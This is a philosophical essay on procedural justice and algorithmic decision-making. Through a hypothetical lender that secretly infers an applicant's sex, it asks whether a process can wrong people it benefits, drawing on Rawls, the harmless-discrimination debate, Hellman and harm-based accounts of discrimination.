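# Procedural Justice as a Test for Algorithmic Systems: When a Process Wrongs People It Benefits

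## What procedural justice is and what the claim about algorithms says

Procedural justice is fairness in how someone reaches a decision. Its usual counterpart is distributive justice, which is fairness in who gets which benefits and burdens. A decision can be fair in one sense but not the other. A manager who awards a bonus by drawing a name from a hat may happen to pick the employee who deserved it most, but the rest of the staff can still object to how the manager chose.

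Philosophers, lawyers and social psychologists developed most of the theory of procedural justice with courts, police and employers in mind. Researchers now apply it to software that scores loan applicants, sorts job applications or selects patients for extra care. Most criticism of such software concerns its results: whom it turns down, how often it errs, and whether the errors fall more heavily on one group. A narrower and odder claim is that an organisation can wrong someone through the way its software works even when the software benefits them, for instance if it guesses their sex or race without telling them and acts on the guess.

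The claim depends on the fairness of a procedure being more than the fairness of its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice gives two reasons to think it is. First, sometimes no result is fair in itself. Neither team has a claim to bat first, for example, but a coin toss is still a fair way to decide. Second, a procedure that aims at a just result may have merits or faults of its own. A different procedure that reached the same result could therefore be objectionable, for example because it forced people to disclose something humiliating or gave them no proper chance to put their case.

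### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the political philosopher Rawls (1999) sorted procedures by whether a standard for the right outcome exists independently of the procedure and whether any procedure is sure to meet that standard.

Perfect procedural justice has both an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure that is sure to produce it. Suppose several people want to share a cake equally, so one of them cuts it and takes the last slice. Because the cutter gets whatever the others leave, they will cut evenly, assuming they have a steady hand and want as much cake as possible.

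In imperfect procedural justice, there is a standard for the right outcome but no procedure that is certain to reach it. Rawls's example is a criminal trial. A court should convict if and only if the defendant committed the offence, but no rules of evidence always produce that result. Rawls holds that when a properly conducted trial convicts an innocent person, the injustice comes from an unlucky combination of circumstances and is no one's fault.

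Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for a fair outcome. If people place fair bets, voluntarily and without cheating, the money they hold at the end is fairly distributed, whoever holds it. Rawls adds that the betting must actually take place. Fair gambling could produce almost any distribution of cash, so a distribution isn't fair just because it could have come about that way.

A lender's scoring system is closest to the criminal trial. Whether an applicant will repay is a fact independent of the lender's method, and no method predicts it every time. Hiring is similar, though the standard is less clear. An employer who wants reliable staff may have to judge applicants by references from earlier employers, and those references may carry a bias against women that is unrelated to reliability.

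Because a standard exists, results are good evidence about a lending procedure. If borrowers default far more often than the lender predicted, its scoring is faulty. A single result shows much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that a score giving people a 0.7 chance of some outcome can be accurate if seven in ten of them have it, whatever happens to any particular person. The lender's evidence is also one-sided, because it learns which of its borrowers defaulted but not what the applicants it refused would have done.

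If the trial is the right comparison, a process may wrong someone even when its result is good. In *Grounding Procedural Rights*, Adams considers Mary, who culpably commits a crime. The authorities then punish her without a trial. She deserves the punishment, so the outcome is correct. Adams takes the intuitive verdict to be that the punishment still wrongs her, because she has a right not to be punished without a trial.

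The statistical tests that computer scientists commonly use for fairness cannot register a complaint like Mary's. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, follow Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in grouping these tests into three families. Write S for a trait such as sex, Y for what actually happens (1 for repayment, 0 for default) and Ŷ for the system's prediction. Independence demands equal approval rates:

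P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

Separation requires that people who will repay have the same chance of approval in each group, and that people who will not repay do too. Sufficiency requires that a given prediction come true equally often in each group. All of these are properties of the joint distribution of S, Y and Ŷ. Two lenders whose decisions and repayments match person for person therefore score the same, even if only one of them guessed each applicant's sex when deciding.

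Some researchers prefer to start from pure procedural justice. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, a 2023 paper, models the process that generates the data behind a decision. It proposes decoupling the objectionable components of that process and then carrying out the procedure impartially. Part of the motive is that fairness tests defined on outcomes conflict with one another. The approach has some appeal for deciding how a lender should spread its mistakes between groups, where no agreed standard exists. It fits less well for deciding whether a particular applicant should get a loan, since repayment supplies a standard there. Rawls also held that a procedure of this kind exists only against a background of just institutions, and a lender whose applicants' incomes reflect past discrimination can hardly assume that background.

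### Rules for judging a procedure

Rawls's scheme classifies procedures by their relation to results. It leaves open what makes one procedure fairer than another, and the best-known checklist for that comes from psychology. Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules by which people judge whether a procedure is fair, which Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), defines roughly as follows:

- **Consistency:** the procedure gives similar treatment and outcomes across people, over time, or both.
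- **Bias suppression:** it keeps out favouritism and other external biases.
- **Accuracy:** it produces decisions of objectively high quality.
- **Correctability:** it offers ways to put right unfair or mistaken decisions.
- **Representativeness:** the people whom a decision affects have a part in making it.
- **Ethicality:** the process accords with general standards of fairness and morality.

In their 1975 work on legal disputes, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker divided having a say into control over the opportunity to present evidence (process control) and control over the final decision (decision control). A litigant before a judge typically has considerable process control but no decision control.

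The rules can conflict. Tyler cites an argument that magistrates can fit a sentence to the individual offender only if they are free to give very different sentences for the same crime, so improving the quality of decisions makes them less consistent. A lender may face a similar choice. Information about an applicant's group can make the lender's predictions more accurate, but using it means giving different scores to people with identical financial records.

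A second caution is that the list describes how people judge whether a procedure is fair. Much procedural justice research is also empirical. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), for example, applies the theory to automated decisions in education and employment by studying the perceptions of the people affected. Such work can show that people resent a procedure, but not whether their resentment is justified. The rule of ethicality does not answer that question either, because it refers back to general standards of morality.

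### Harm, wrong and "procedural harm"

Writers on algorithms who define harm at all usually borrow the definition from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a harm is a setback to someone's interests that leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The situation they would otherwise have been in is called the baseline, and whether an outcome counts as a harm can depend on which baseline one chooses. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) object that these writers tend to leave out the other half of Feinberg's account, which distinguishes wrongs from harms. To wrong someone is to treat them unjustly, that is, to fail to give them the treatment they are due, whether or not they end up worse off.

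People are often harmed without being wronged, as when a company's software justifiably selects an employee for redundancy and the employee loses their livelihood. Cases of wrong without harm are harder to find, though philosophers have proposed several. For example, an employer might reject an applicant out of prejudice when the applicant would have turned the job down anyway. Feinberg thought that few wrongs are entirely harmless.

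A wrong also requires a wrongdoer. An earthquake can harm people but cannot wrong them, while a builder who ignored the safety code can do both. Software cannot wrong people either, so if an automated decision wrongs somebody, the party at fault is the firm or public body that built the system or chose to use it.

Writers use the phrase "procedural harm" for two different things. Some mean a wrong without any harm, where the process was unjust but the person lost nothing by it. Others mean a real but non-material loss, most often a loss of dignity. Anna Lauren Hoffmann, whose work Diberardino and colleagues discuss, distinguishes distributional harms from dignitary harms, which are affronts to a person's self-respect. Lawyers also use the term "dignitary harm". Bayefsky (2021), in *Remedies and Respect*, considers whether courts should repair such harm, given the common criticism that dignity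 is malleable and difficult to measure.

The difference matters most for people who never learn how a decision about them was made. A secret procedure may do them no dignitary harm if such harm means damage to a person's sense of their own worth. It can still do them dignitary harm if that means an affront that occurs whether or not anyone notices, but this kind of harm is hard to distinguish from a wrong.

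Wronging people is easily confused with harming them, as a remark by Rawls shows. He allows that shutting some groups out of important positions might make everyone better off, including the excluded, and says that the excluded would still be right to feel unjustly treated "even though they benefited". But part of his explanation is that they miss the self-realisation that comes from exercising a skilled social role, which he counts among the main forms of human good. They gain in one way and lose in another, so the passage only partly supports the idea that a process can wrong people who lose nothing.

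### Protected attributes, proxies and reliance

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex or religion, on which law or morality restricts differential treatment. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. The standard example is a lender that trains its model on records with no column for race. The model uses an applicant's ZIP code to predict repayment. Where housing is segregated, ZIP code also tracks race, so the lender may reject mostly the same people as it would if the model used race directly.

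This is why deleting an attribute's column from the data does not reliably remove its influence. If the attribute helps predict the outcome and the remaining data contain information about it, a model trained to predict the outcome will tend to use that information, even if no programmer intends it to.

Which features count as proxies is disputed. On one account, a feature is a proxy if it closely fits the protected attribute statistically. Graduates of women's colleges are nearly all women, but most women did not attend one, and it is unclear whether a fit in only one direction is enough. On another account, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. ZIP code would then not count as a proxy for race, because it also reflects wealth and income, which themselves bear on repayment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on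 algorithms remarks that anyone who feels that ZIP code is a proxy for race may conclude that statistical relationships alone are not enough to define a proxy.

A system relies on a protected attribute when the attribute, or the system's inference of it, causally affects the output or how the system arrives at it. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) formalizes a related idea, "proxy use". The method decomposes a program to find an intermediate computation whose result is strongly associated with the protected class and causally influences the program's output. Both conditions are needed, because a program might compute something that matches sex almost perfectly and then discard it, or give great weight to existing debts, which need not be strongly associated with sex.

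### Ana and Ben

Suppose a lender scores applicants and approves everyone who reaches 600. Approving one applicant never prevents it from approving another. Ana scores 590. The lender's system infers from her data that she is a woman and adds 20 points, because women in the lender's records default less often than men. The lender approves her at 610. It never asked Ana her sex, and it doesn't tell her about the added points. Ben scores 595. The system adds nothing, and the lender refuses him.

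| | Initial score | Points for inferred sex | Final score | Decision | Decision without the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 590 | 20 | 610 | Approved | Refused |
| Ben | 595 | 0 | 595 | Refused | Refused |

Suppose also that the guess about Ana is correct, the loan suits her, and she repays it. The lender reached the right result by the standard of imperfect procedural justice, and Ana got a loan she would not have got from a system that makes no such inference. The claim is that the lender may still have wronged her. In its modest form, the claim is only that the lender did her a pro tanto wrong, which is one that counts against what it did but that other considerations, including the loan, can outweigh.

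Diberardino and colleagues make a claim of this type about a real system, a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to assign extra care. The algorithm used the cost of past care to measure how ill patients were, so it understated the needs of Black patients, on whom less money had been spent. Carey and Wu report that 17.7% of the patients it selected were Black, and that correcting the bias would have raised the share to 46.5%. Diberardino and colleagues hold that the system wronged the white patients who gained from it as well as the Black patients who lost, because it treated both unjustly. That reason comes close to restating the conclusion. The example also makes it hard to tell whose complaint supports the claim, since some patients gained from the same misallocation of care that harmed others. Ana's case avoids this difficulty because her approval takes nothing from Ben.

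Ben does have a complaint, the more familiar comparative kind. He scored higher than Ana, but she got a loan and he did not, and he would have reached 615 if the system had taken him for a woman. Whether the lender harmed him depends on the baseline. He would still fall five points short if the lender stopped inferring sex, but he would get his loan if it gave everybody the 20 points.

Ana cannot complain that others fared better, because in the relevant respect they did not. Nor can she simply claim Ben's grievance as her own, although she may well dislike having gained from a rule that was unfair to him. Any complaint of her own has to be non-comparative, meaning that it concerns the treatment she was due regardless of what anyone else received. Even if Ben had never applied, she might object that the lender guessed her sex without her knowledge, decided her case on other women's repayment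 records, and gave her no chance to correct the guess or object to its use.

Mary's case gives Ana's some support, but less than it first seems to. The people who skipped Mary's trial harm her, even if she deserves it, whereas Ana receives something she asked for. Someone could think that an institution owes people a fair hearing before it hurts them but not before it helps them.

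## The view that a process can wrong the people it benefits

Mary loses something when the authorities skip her trial, so her case cannot show that a process wrongs people who lose nothing by it. The best-developed argument for that stronger claim comes from the philosophy of discrimination, and its examples don't involve software. In *Harmless Discrimination*, Slavny and Parr (2016) describe a series of cases in which someone acts on prejudice, changing the details until the person treated this way ends up better off. They argue that if the prejudiced act still seems wrong, something other than its consequences must make it wrong.

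They argue against the harm-based account of discrimination, which the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has defended at length. On this account, when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would have been in some suitable alternative situation. Defenders can choose among several baselines for this comparison, and can count harm to third parties as well as to the person discriminated against.

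### Taking the harm away

Lippert-Rasmussen himself provides the first case. In Germany in the 1930s, the head of a university discriminates against a Jewish employee over promotion, which forces him to emigrate to the United States, where he does much better than he would have done at home. The head of the university surely wronged him. But the employee benefited only by luck, and the discrimination also contributed to a persecution that harmed many other people, so a defender of the harm-based account can explain in several ways why the act was wrong. Slavny and Parr want cases that rule out those explanations.

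In the hypothetical case *Cambridge University*, an admissions officer called Helen dislikes being around students with dark skin and rejects their applications for that reason. She also believes it would be wrong to harm them, so she uses her connections to get each of them a place at Oxford that they would not otherwise have had. The places are extra, so nobody else loses out, and the applicants do not mind which of the two universities they attend. Helen hides what she is doing well enough that it does not encourage other racists. Her discrimination therefore causes no net harm, and this is not a matter of luck, because she would not discriminate if she could not find the places.

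The applicants still lose the chance to go to Cambridge, so someone could say that Helen harms them in that one respect and then compensates them. In *Cambridge University 2*, she no longer rejects anybody. She arranges the Oxford place as an additional option, presumably hoping that the applicants will take it, so they gain an opportunity without losing any.

Two other cases are set outside university admissions. In *Capricious Teacher*, a disaffected teacher gives her pupils detentions they do not deserve. She spares the pupils from ethnic minorities because she prefers to avoid their company. Those pupils get no detention, just as they would from a fair teacher, and they fare better than their classmates. In *Racist Voter*, the staff of a firm vote on whether to appoint an applicant. One votes against her because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint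 her. He does not harm her or even expose her to a risk of losing the job.

*Cambridge University 3* is the same as the second version except that the victims would rather go to Oxford, so Helen offers them something they want more than what they applied for. Slavny and Parr hold that she still acts wrongly, and that the most promising explanation is her motive, which is to avoid spending time around these students.

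They concede that the wrong is clearest when the benefit is slight, and that a large enough benefit may defeat it. A possible example is an admissions officer at a much lower-ranked university who got applicants into Oxford, though they leave the question open. How much they concede depends on what "defeat" means. If a large benefit outweighs the wrong, the officer's conduct was permissible overall but the applicants still have a complaint, which they would not have if the benefit cancelled the wrong. Ana's benefit is not slight, since she would have no loan without the 20 points. The claim that the lender did her a pro tanto wrong therefore holds only if the benefit outweighs the wrong without cancelling it.

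*Capricious Teacher* resembles Ana's case more closely than any of the Cambridge cases do, because the minority pupils get the right result through a bad process. It is also the case where it is easiest to doubt that the beneficiaries are wronged, because the pupils in detention are the obvious victims, and a reader who disapproves of the teacher may mostly be reacting to her treatment of them.

### Two objections to the harm-based account

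Slavny and Parr draw two objections from the cases. The conditions objection is that discrimination can be wrong without harming anyone, so harm is not a necessary condition for wrongness. The explanation objection is that harm does not adequately explain why wrongful discrimination is wrong.

A defender of the harm-based account might concede that harmless discrimination can be wrong for some other reason, but maintain that when discrimination does cause harm, the harm alone makes it wrong. Slavny and Parr respond by changing the Helen case so that the applicants she rejects out of prejudice have no places at Oxford and lose a good education. They agree that her conduct is now worse, since the amount of harm affects how wrong it is. But whatever made it wrong when the applicants could go to Oxford still applies, so the harm cannot be the whole explanation. They add that many people could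 tell that Helen acts wrongly without knowing whether she harmed anyone.

That last point is the weaker of the two. Because drunk driving is dangerous, people also condemn it without waiting to hear whether there was a crash, and they may condemn Helen quickly for the same sort of reason. The comparison between the two versions of Helen is better evidence, but only for readers who already think she acts wrongly when nobody is worse off. Harm theorists can reply that in those cases she merely shows a bad character.

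Someone could also accept that Helen acts wrongly but deny that she wrongs the applicants, since perhaps she wrongs only Cambridge, by misusing the authority it gave her. Slavny and Parr answer with a racist millionaire who gives money to people he picks at random from the phone book, skipping the names he dislikes. He has no employer to betray, yet he seems to discriminate wrongfully. They also argue that this explanation leaves out the applicants, who are victims too. Similarly, a lender that secretly infers sex may be breaking its own published policy, but that would not show that it had wronged Ana.

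### What the wrong consists in

Among philosophers who doubt that harm explains the wrong, some look for the explanation in the discriminator's mind and others in what the act means.

Alexander (1992), in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong?*, took the first approach. He argued that discrimination is wrong when the discriminator acts on a false judgement that the victim has lower moral worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a counterexample from Lippert-Rasmussen. Suppose that animals and humans have equal moral status, and that two experimenters perform the same painful experiments on animals. One falsely believes that animals have a lower status, while the other correctly believes that they are equals. The first experimenter does not seem more disrespectful than the second, so the false belief cannot be the source of the disrespect. Alexander has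 since abandoned his early view. Alexander (2016), in *Is Wrongful Discrimination Really Wrong?*, finds none of the existing explanations persuasive and concludes that if discrimination is wrongful, "we still don't know why it is".

Slavny and Parr say the wrong lies in the reasons that do or do not motivate the discriminator. Helen treats skin colour as a reason to turn people away, and so may fail to respect their equal moral status. They present this only as the outline of a theory, and do not say how to understand equal moral status or what distinguishes discrimination from other kinds of disrespect.

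Benjamin Eidelson's account is more definite. In his view, to respect people as equals, a decision-maker must try to find out what their interests are and give those interests the same weight as anyone else's. Both experimenters fail to do this. The one who knows that animals are equals does worse, because he acts in contempt of something he accepts. Eidelson also thinks that people deserve respect as individuals, which roughly means that anyone judging them should give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how they have chosen to live, instead of relying only on the groups they belong to.

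In *It's Not the Thought That Counts* (2005), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman rejects the search for bad intentions, arguing that it confuses whether an act is wrong with whether the person who did it is to blame. People can classify others by a trait without meaning to. Orchestras, for example, hold auditions behind a screen partly because even a well-motivated director may find it hard to avoid bias. In her later book, Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. An act demeans people only if it conveys that they are unworthy of equal concern and the person doing it has power over them. T. M. Scanlon similarly finds discrimination objectionable when its victims can reasonably attribute an offensive meaning to it.

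A standard criticism of such views is that meaning may not matter in its own right. A tourist might repeat a foreign slur without knowing what it means. If the slur hurts nobody and the tourist's ignorance is innocent, it isn't clear that the tourist has done anything wrong.

A different problem for the accounts based on reasons is that the reasons behind an act may not affect whether it is permissible. Someone who saves a drowning swimmer in hope of a reward still acts permissibly. Scanlon accepts this as a general rule, though he allows that discrimination may be an exception. Slavny and Parr doubt the rule. They imagine a woman whose family will be killed unless she robs a post office. She robs it, but only because she enjoys the thrill of crime. They think she acts impermissibly, even though the robbery would have been justified if she had done it to save her family. If they are right,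 discrimination does not need to be treated as an exception.

### What these accounts imply for Ana

Helen, the teacher and the voter all act out of racial aversion, but the lender has nothing against women. It gives Ana 20 extra points because women in its records default less often. This difference in motive weakens nearly every version of her complaint.

On Alexander's early view, Ana has no complaint, because the lender does not think that women matter less. Eidelson's requirement of equal weight does not help her much either, since the lender did not discount her interests. On Slavny and Parr's view, her complaint depends on whether the lender acted on a wrong sort of reason. Sex does predict repayment in the lender's records, so Ana would need to show that using someone's sex as evidence is disrespectful even when the evidence is sound and works in that person's favour, which Slavny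 and Parr's cases do not establish.

Ana's best argument appeals to respect for individuals. Her own finances earned her 590 points, and other women's repayments earned her the remaining 20. Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, consider a similar complaint about software that courts use to predict reoffending. They think its most plausible form is that the software uses an unjustifiably coarse predictor and ignores information that would allow a finer judgement. They add that the complaint is weaker against machine learning, which can draw on much more detailed data than older checklists. So Ana's complaint depends on what else the lender could have looked at. If a year of her bank statements would have shown that she was reliable, the lender was lazy not to check them, but if nothing else available would have shown it, she has much less to object to.

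The accounts based on meaning also seem at first not to help Ana, because "Women repay their loans" is a compliment and does not convey that women deserve less concern. But a favour can still be demeaning, depending on what lies behind it. Suppose the lender's managers add the points because they think women cannot be expected to qualify on their own merits. Ana gets the same 610 points and the same loan, but Hellman could say that the practice demeans her, and Scanlon that she can reasonably take offence. Or suppose the managers want more female borrowers because they think women are too timid to dispute unfair charges. Slavny and Parr could then object to the lender's reasons, and Eidelson could object that the lender gives women's interests too little weight.

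The standard definition of discrimination requires the victim to suffer some disadvantage. Ana suffers none, so the lender may not have discriminated against her. Some philosophers reject that requirement. They cite paternalistic rules that benefit people because of a trait without asking them, such as a ban on women doing dangerous work. Slavny and Parr note that Jonathan Quong, writing about paternalism, also concludes that an act can wrong the person it benefits. Even if the lender did not discriminate against Ana, it could have wronged her in some other way.

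### The objection that software has no motives

Philosophers devised these accounts with human discriminators in mind, and Ana's lender has so far had human reasons. Suppose instead that its engineers trained a model on old loan records that had no column for sex. The model learned to infer from the other columns which applicants were women, and to score them higher. Nobody at the lender asked for this or knows about it. A scoring model has no contempt or bad motives, so if the wrong lies in either, it is hard to see where in this process it could be.

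Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, makes the problem more exact by using the philosopher Lily Hu's distinction between reasons and causes. In one example, Jack, an employer, sincerely rejects race as a consideration in hiring. But he unconsciously sees Jamal, who is black, as less qualified because of his race, and so he hires Jane, who is white. On the reasons view, Jack did not treat Jamal worse because of his race, since he did not himself take race as a reason. On the causes view he did, because Jamal's race caused him to mark the application down. A machine-learning system has no genuine reasons of its own, so on the reasons view it will almost never discriminate by proxy unless a person has told it to.

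Hellman prefers the causes view, under which software can discriminate, but this view can count too many decisions as discrimination. Race affects income, and income helps to predict repayment, so a lender that looks at income might count as treating people differently because of their race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example. A landlord turns away a tenant because of her religion, which she learned from her parents, who learned it from theirs. The grandparents' teaching is also among the causes of the refusal, but it would be odd to say that the landlord refused her because of it. The causes view therefore needs a separate account of why some causes make a decision wrong, and Hellman bases hers on what the decision expresses.

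A violation of rights might also explain how a process can wrong someone it benefits, whatever the motives or intentions behind it. In an example that Diberardino and colleagues adapt, a hiring algorithm at Company A rejects a qualified applicant because she belongs to a protected class. She disliked Company A, would have refused its offer, and gladly takes a job at Company B. They hold that Company A's algorithm wronged her without necessarily harming her, because the rejection violated her rights.

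However, Diberardino and colleagues' example is like the first version of Helen's case, not the third, because Company A withholds an offer. A right not to be rejected because of one's sex would not help Ana, because the lender approved her. She would need a right against the inference itself, and Diberardino and colleagues do not argue for one. They also list people's intentions and knowledge among the things to consider in judging whether conduct is wrongful.

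The software itself cannot wrong Ana, so any wrong would have to lie in something about the people or organisation behind it.

### Designers and deployers

The lender's engineers chose the data and decided what to test for. Diberardino and colleagues propose a strict rule that people in this position should not create a system if they can reasonably anticipate that it will produce a wrong. Eidelson's account suggests why carelessness might itself be disrespectful. If respect requires trying to find out what people's interests are, engineers who never check how their model treats applicants fail to show them respect, even if they feel no ill will.

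This covers much unintended reliance, because it has been common knowledge for years that models find proxies. But it does not cover a case in which the engineers tested for every proxy they could reasonably think of and missed an obscure one. Applying the rule against building systems that produce wrongs also requires already knowing which results are wrongs, so the rule cannot establish that Ana's approval was one.

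The lender's managers are responsible for a different choice, which is whether to keep using the model. Suppose an audit in June reveals that the model has been using people's sex to score them, and the managers keep it because it makes money. They now have knowledge and reasons of their own, so the accounts based on reasons apply to them. Their reason still differs from Helen's, since they keep the model despite its use of sex, not because of it. That distinction matters in American constitutional law. But keeping the model may show indifference to the people it scores.

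This reply makes the wrong depend on timing. It implies that the lender did not wrong Ana if it approved her in May, but did wrong another woman with the same finances and the same 20 points if it approved her in July. That is a sensible way to assign blame, but a strange result for anyone who thinks the wrong lies in the process, since the process was the same in both months. The reply also gives the managers a reason not to commission the audit, unless they have a separate duty to check.

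### The public meaning of the practice

Davies and Douglas consider whether a practice can express disrespect regardless of what the people involved think. They imagine two isolated towns, Springfield and Shelbyville. The people of Springfield hate the people of Shelbyville simply for living there, and the towns avoid each other. Neither knows that everyone in Springfield is white and everyone in Shelbyville is black, or that earlier generations in Springfield drove the black residents out through racism and economic disadvantage. Then a man from Springfield visits Shelbyville and tells his friends what he has found, and their hatred continues as before.

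Davies and Douglas doubt that saying "I want nothing to do with anyone from Shelbyville" expresses racial disrespect when people in Springfield don't know the two towns' racial makeup. Once most of them know, Davies and Douglas think it plausibly does, even if the speaker is one of the few who haven't heard. They compare this to a sentencing tool that has learned a perfect proxy for race, a combination of other variables that captures the whole correlation between race and recorded reoffending. Once that is widely known, continuing to use the tool may be as disrespectful as using race openly, if its users make no effort to soften its racial meaning or effects and members of an oppressed group reasonably see its use as a sign of indifference to past injustice. Davies and Douglas are much less sure about a weak proxy. If Shelbyville were only 55 per cent black and Springfield 55 per cent white,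 expressing hatred of people from Shelbyville would not so clearly convey a racial message.

This reply does not depend on anyone's motives, but Davies and Douglas's version does depend on publicity. Ana's lender and its customers are like Springfield before the visit. Hellman's version may also cover practices that nobody knows about. She discusses a system that marked down job applications from graduates of Wellesley and another women's college. No one intended to exclude women, but excluding Wellesley graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women, so she thinks law and morality should treat it the same way. On this approach, one could ask what a reasonable observer would make of the practice if they knew about it, whether or not anyone does.

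Even so, the approach works best for features with a recognised meaning. Wellesley, for example, is widely known as a women's college. But a model could instead identify women from a weighted mixture of shopping times, phone settings and payment dates, which has no recognised meaning. Such a mixture would probably fail Hellman's test, which requires a proxy to have an expressive resonance similar to that of the trait it stands in for. A reasonable observer who learned that the mixture identifies women might still object, but to the use of sex, however the model detected it.

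Bigman, Wilson, Arnestad and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, found that people react less strongly to discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. If the meaning of a practice depends partly on how people usually respond to it, discrimination by software may express less disrespect than the same discrimination by a person. But people may equally be too forgiving of software, so the amount of outrage does not settle which interpretation of the practice is reasonable.

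### Treating a trait as a reason without knowing it

Hellman also mentions, without pursuing it, the possibility that some algorithmic processes are similar enough to acting for a reason that they should count as the same thing. Unconscious bias gives this some support. Eidelson suggests that a mental representation of someone as a woman can work as a motivating reason even when the person who has it is unaware of it. If so, acting for a reason doesn't require awareness, only that the decision-maker represents the trait and that this representation sways the decision.

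A model that computes something equivalent to "this applicant is a woman" and then adds 20 points treats sex as a reason. This resembles the "proxy use" that the 2017 paper on data-driven systems formalized, in which an intermediate result both tracks the protected class and influences the output. The test is narrower than the causes view, because a model that uses income without ever computing anyone's sex does not treat sex as a reason, even if sex affects what people earn.

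The obvious objection is that Jack is a person. He has reasons for other things he does, and he could reflect on his bias and try to correct it. A thermostat registers the cold and turns on the heating, but nobody thinks the cold is its reason for doing so in any sense that matters to respect. If a model's internal calculations are the same kind of process, calling them reasons is a figure of speech.

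The objection is weaker if the reason belongs to the lender. Organisations make decisions through procedures, and they can follow a rule that none of their current staff has thought about. Suppose a forgotten line in the lender's manual told clerks to add 20 points for women. The lender would be treating sex as a reason to lend, even if the clerks applied the line automatically and its author had retired long ago. A trained model plays the same role as the manual. Unlike the line in the manual, which someone wrote on purpose, the model's rule has no author, so the comparison isn't perfect. But the lender chose to use the model for its decisions and to act on whatever rules it contained.

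This reply best covers reliance that nobody intended or knew of. It can apply even if the engineers were careful, the managers were never told, and the proxy has no public meaning. It does depend on the view that an organisation can wrong someone when no individual in it is to blame, which Hellman's separation of wrongness from blame allows. If the lender wronged Ana in this way, it might owe her a correction or a better procedure even if nobody deserves punishment.

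However, the reply shows only that the lender treated Ana's sex as a reason, not that doing so was disrespectful. Accounts that depend on contempt or a belief in women's inferiority still do not apply, because neither the model nor anyone at the lender has such an attitude. Eidelson's requirements can more easily apply to a procedure, since one can ask whether a scoring rule gives people's interests equal weight and makes reasonable use of the evidence about each of them. Ana's interests did not suffer, so her complaint would again have to be that the lender judged her partly on other women's repayments when it had better evidence about her own.

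## The view that nothing is wrong unless it makes someone worse off

Someone who thinks that only effects on people's lives can make an act wrong can judge the lender's model the same way as a clerk, by asking whether it left Ana, Ben or anybody else worse off. It doesn't matter to them that a trained model has no motives to examine, or that the mixture of data it relies on may have no public meaning.

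Lippert-Rasmussen applies this idea to discrimination in a harm-based account, which compares people's actual situation with "some suitable alternative situation". As Slavny and Parr reconstruct its most attractive version, discrimination is wrong only if it causes harm, the harm is what makes it wrong, and more harm makes it worse. Harm creates only a presumption of wrongness, which other facts can remove or outweigh. For example, an affirmative action scheme may deny a man a job although he never personally gained from men's advantages. The scheme treats him somewhat unfairly, but it may still be right overall if it makes opportunities fairer.

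Lippert-Rasmussen also gives extra weight to harms to people who are already undeservedly badly off, which helps explain why ordinary discrimination usually seems worse than affirmative action. The account does not commit anyone to maximising total welfare. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one could hold that people have a right not to be harmed in this way, even for the sake of a greater good.

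*Revisiting Harmless Discrimination*, by Parr, quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson's phrase for the intuition behind this view, "no harm, no wrong". The intuition has considerable force in a case like Ana's. People who say that someone has wronged them can normally point to something they lost, but Ana received a loan that she wanted and could afford.

### Choosing a baseline

The result of applying Lippert-Rasmussen's definition depends largely on what counts as "suitable". The lender could have treated men and women alike by adding points for nobody or for everybody, and the verdict on Ben depends on which alternative is used.

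| Alternative situation | Ana | Ben | Who is worse off in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No points for anyone | 590, refused | 595, refused | Nobody, and Ana is better off |
| 20 points for everyone | 610, approved | 615, approved | Ben |
| The lender openly asks each applicant's sex and adds 20 points for women | 610, approved | 595, refused | Nobody |

Ana is not worse off by any of these comparisons. Ben is worse off only compared with a lender that gives him 20 points too. Anyone who uses that comparison as the baseline would have to explain why the lender owes him those points. The fact that he would be better off with them isn't enough, since every applicant just below the line would be too. The explanation would probably appeal to equal treatment, in which case what counts as harm would depend on a view about fairness.

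Ben would have got the loan if he had been a woman, so the lender held his sex against him. But this does not show that the practice made him worse off, because the lender would have refused him even without the practice.

Lippert-Rasmussen considers three general baselines for judging whether discrimination harmed someone. The Straightforward Account compares what happened with what would have happened without the discriminatory act. The No-Discrimination Baseline also supposes that nobody else discriminates afterwards, and the Ideal Baseline supposes that everyone else acts permissibly afterwards. Under the last two, the head of the university may have harmed the Jewish employee who prospered after leaving Nazi Germany, because the employee might have done well at home if others had not gone on to persecute him.

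But removing other people's wrongs from the comparison can have odd results. Suppose a second lender offers cheaper loans and would have approved Ana if it did not turn women away. Under the No-Discrimination Baseline, she would have had the cheaper loan, so her actual lender counts as having left her worse off, even though it was the only one willing to lend to her. A defender could use a different baseline for her case, but would need a principle for choosing between baselines that did not depend on already knowing which lender had wronged her.

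### Four responses to harmless discrimination

Harm theorists have several ways to deal with apparently harmless discrimination. One is to say that the benefit was a coincidence. The head of the German university had every reason to expect that his decision would hurt the employee, and perhaps wrongness depends on what people believe or should expect. This reply works for people who benefit by luck, such as borrowers who prosper after a lender carelessly gives them a loan they seemed unable to afford. It does not work for *Cambridge University*, because Helen discriminates only when she can secure a place at Oxford. Ana's benefit was not a coincidence either, since the lender had evidence that she would repay.

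The German case also fits a response that looks beyond the individual. An act that doesn't harm its immediate victim may still add to a practice that harms many people, or encourage others to join in. Helen acts in secret, which rules this out, and Slavny and Parr even imagine that people take her for a champion of racial equality. Even where a harmful practice does exist, one person's contribution may be so small that the practice would do the same damage without it, which makes it hard to explain why that person is responsible for the damage.

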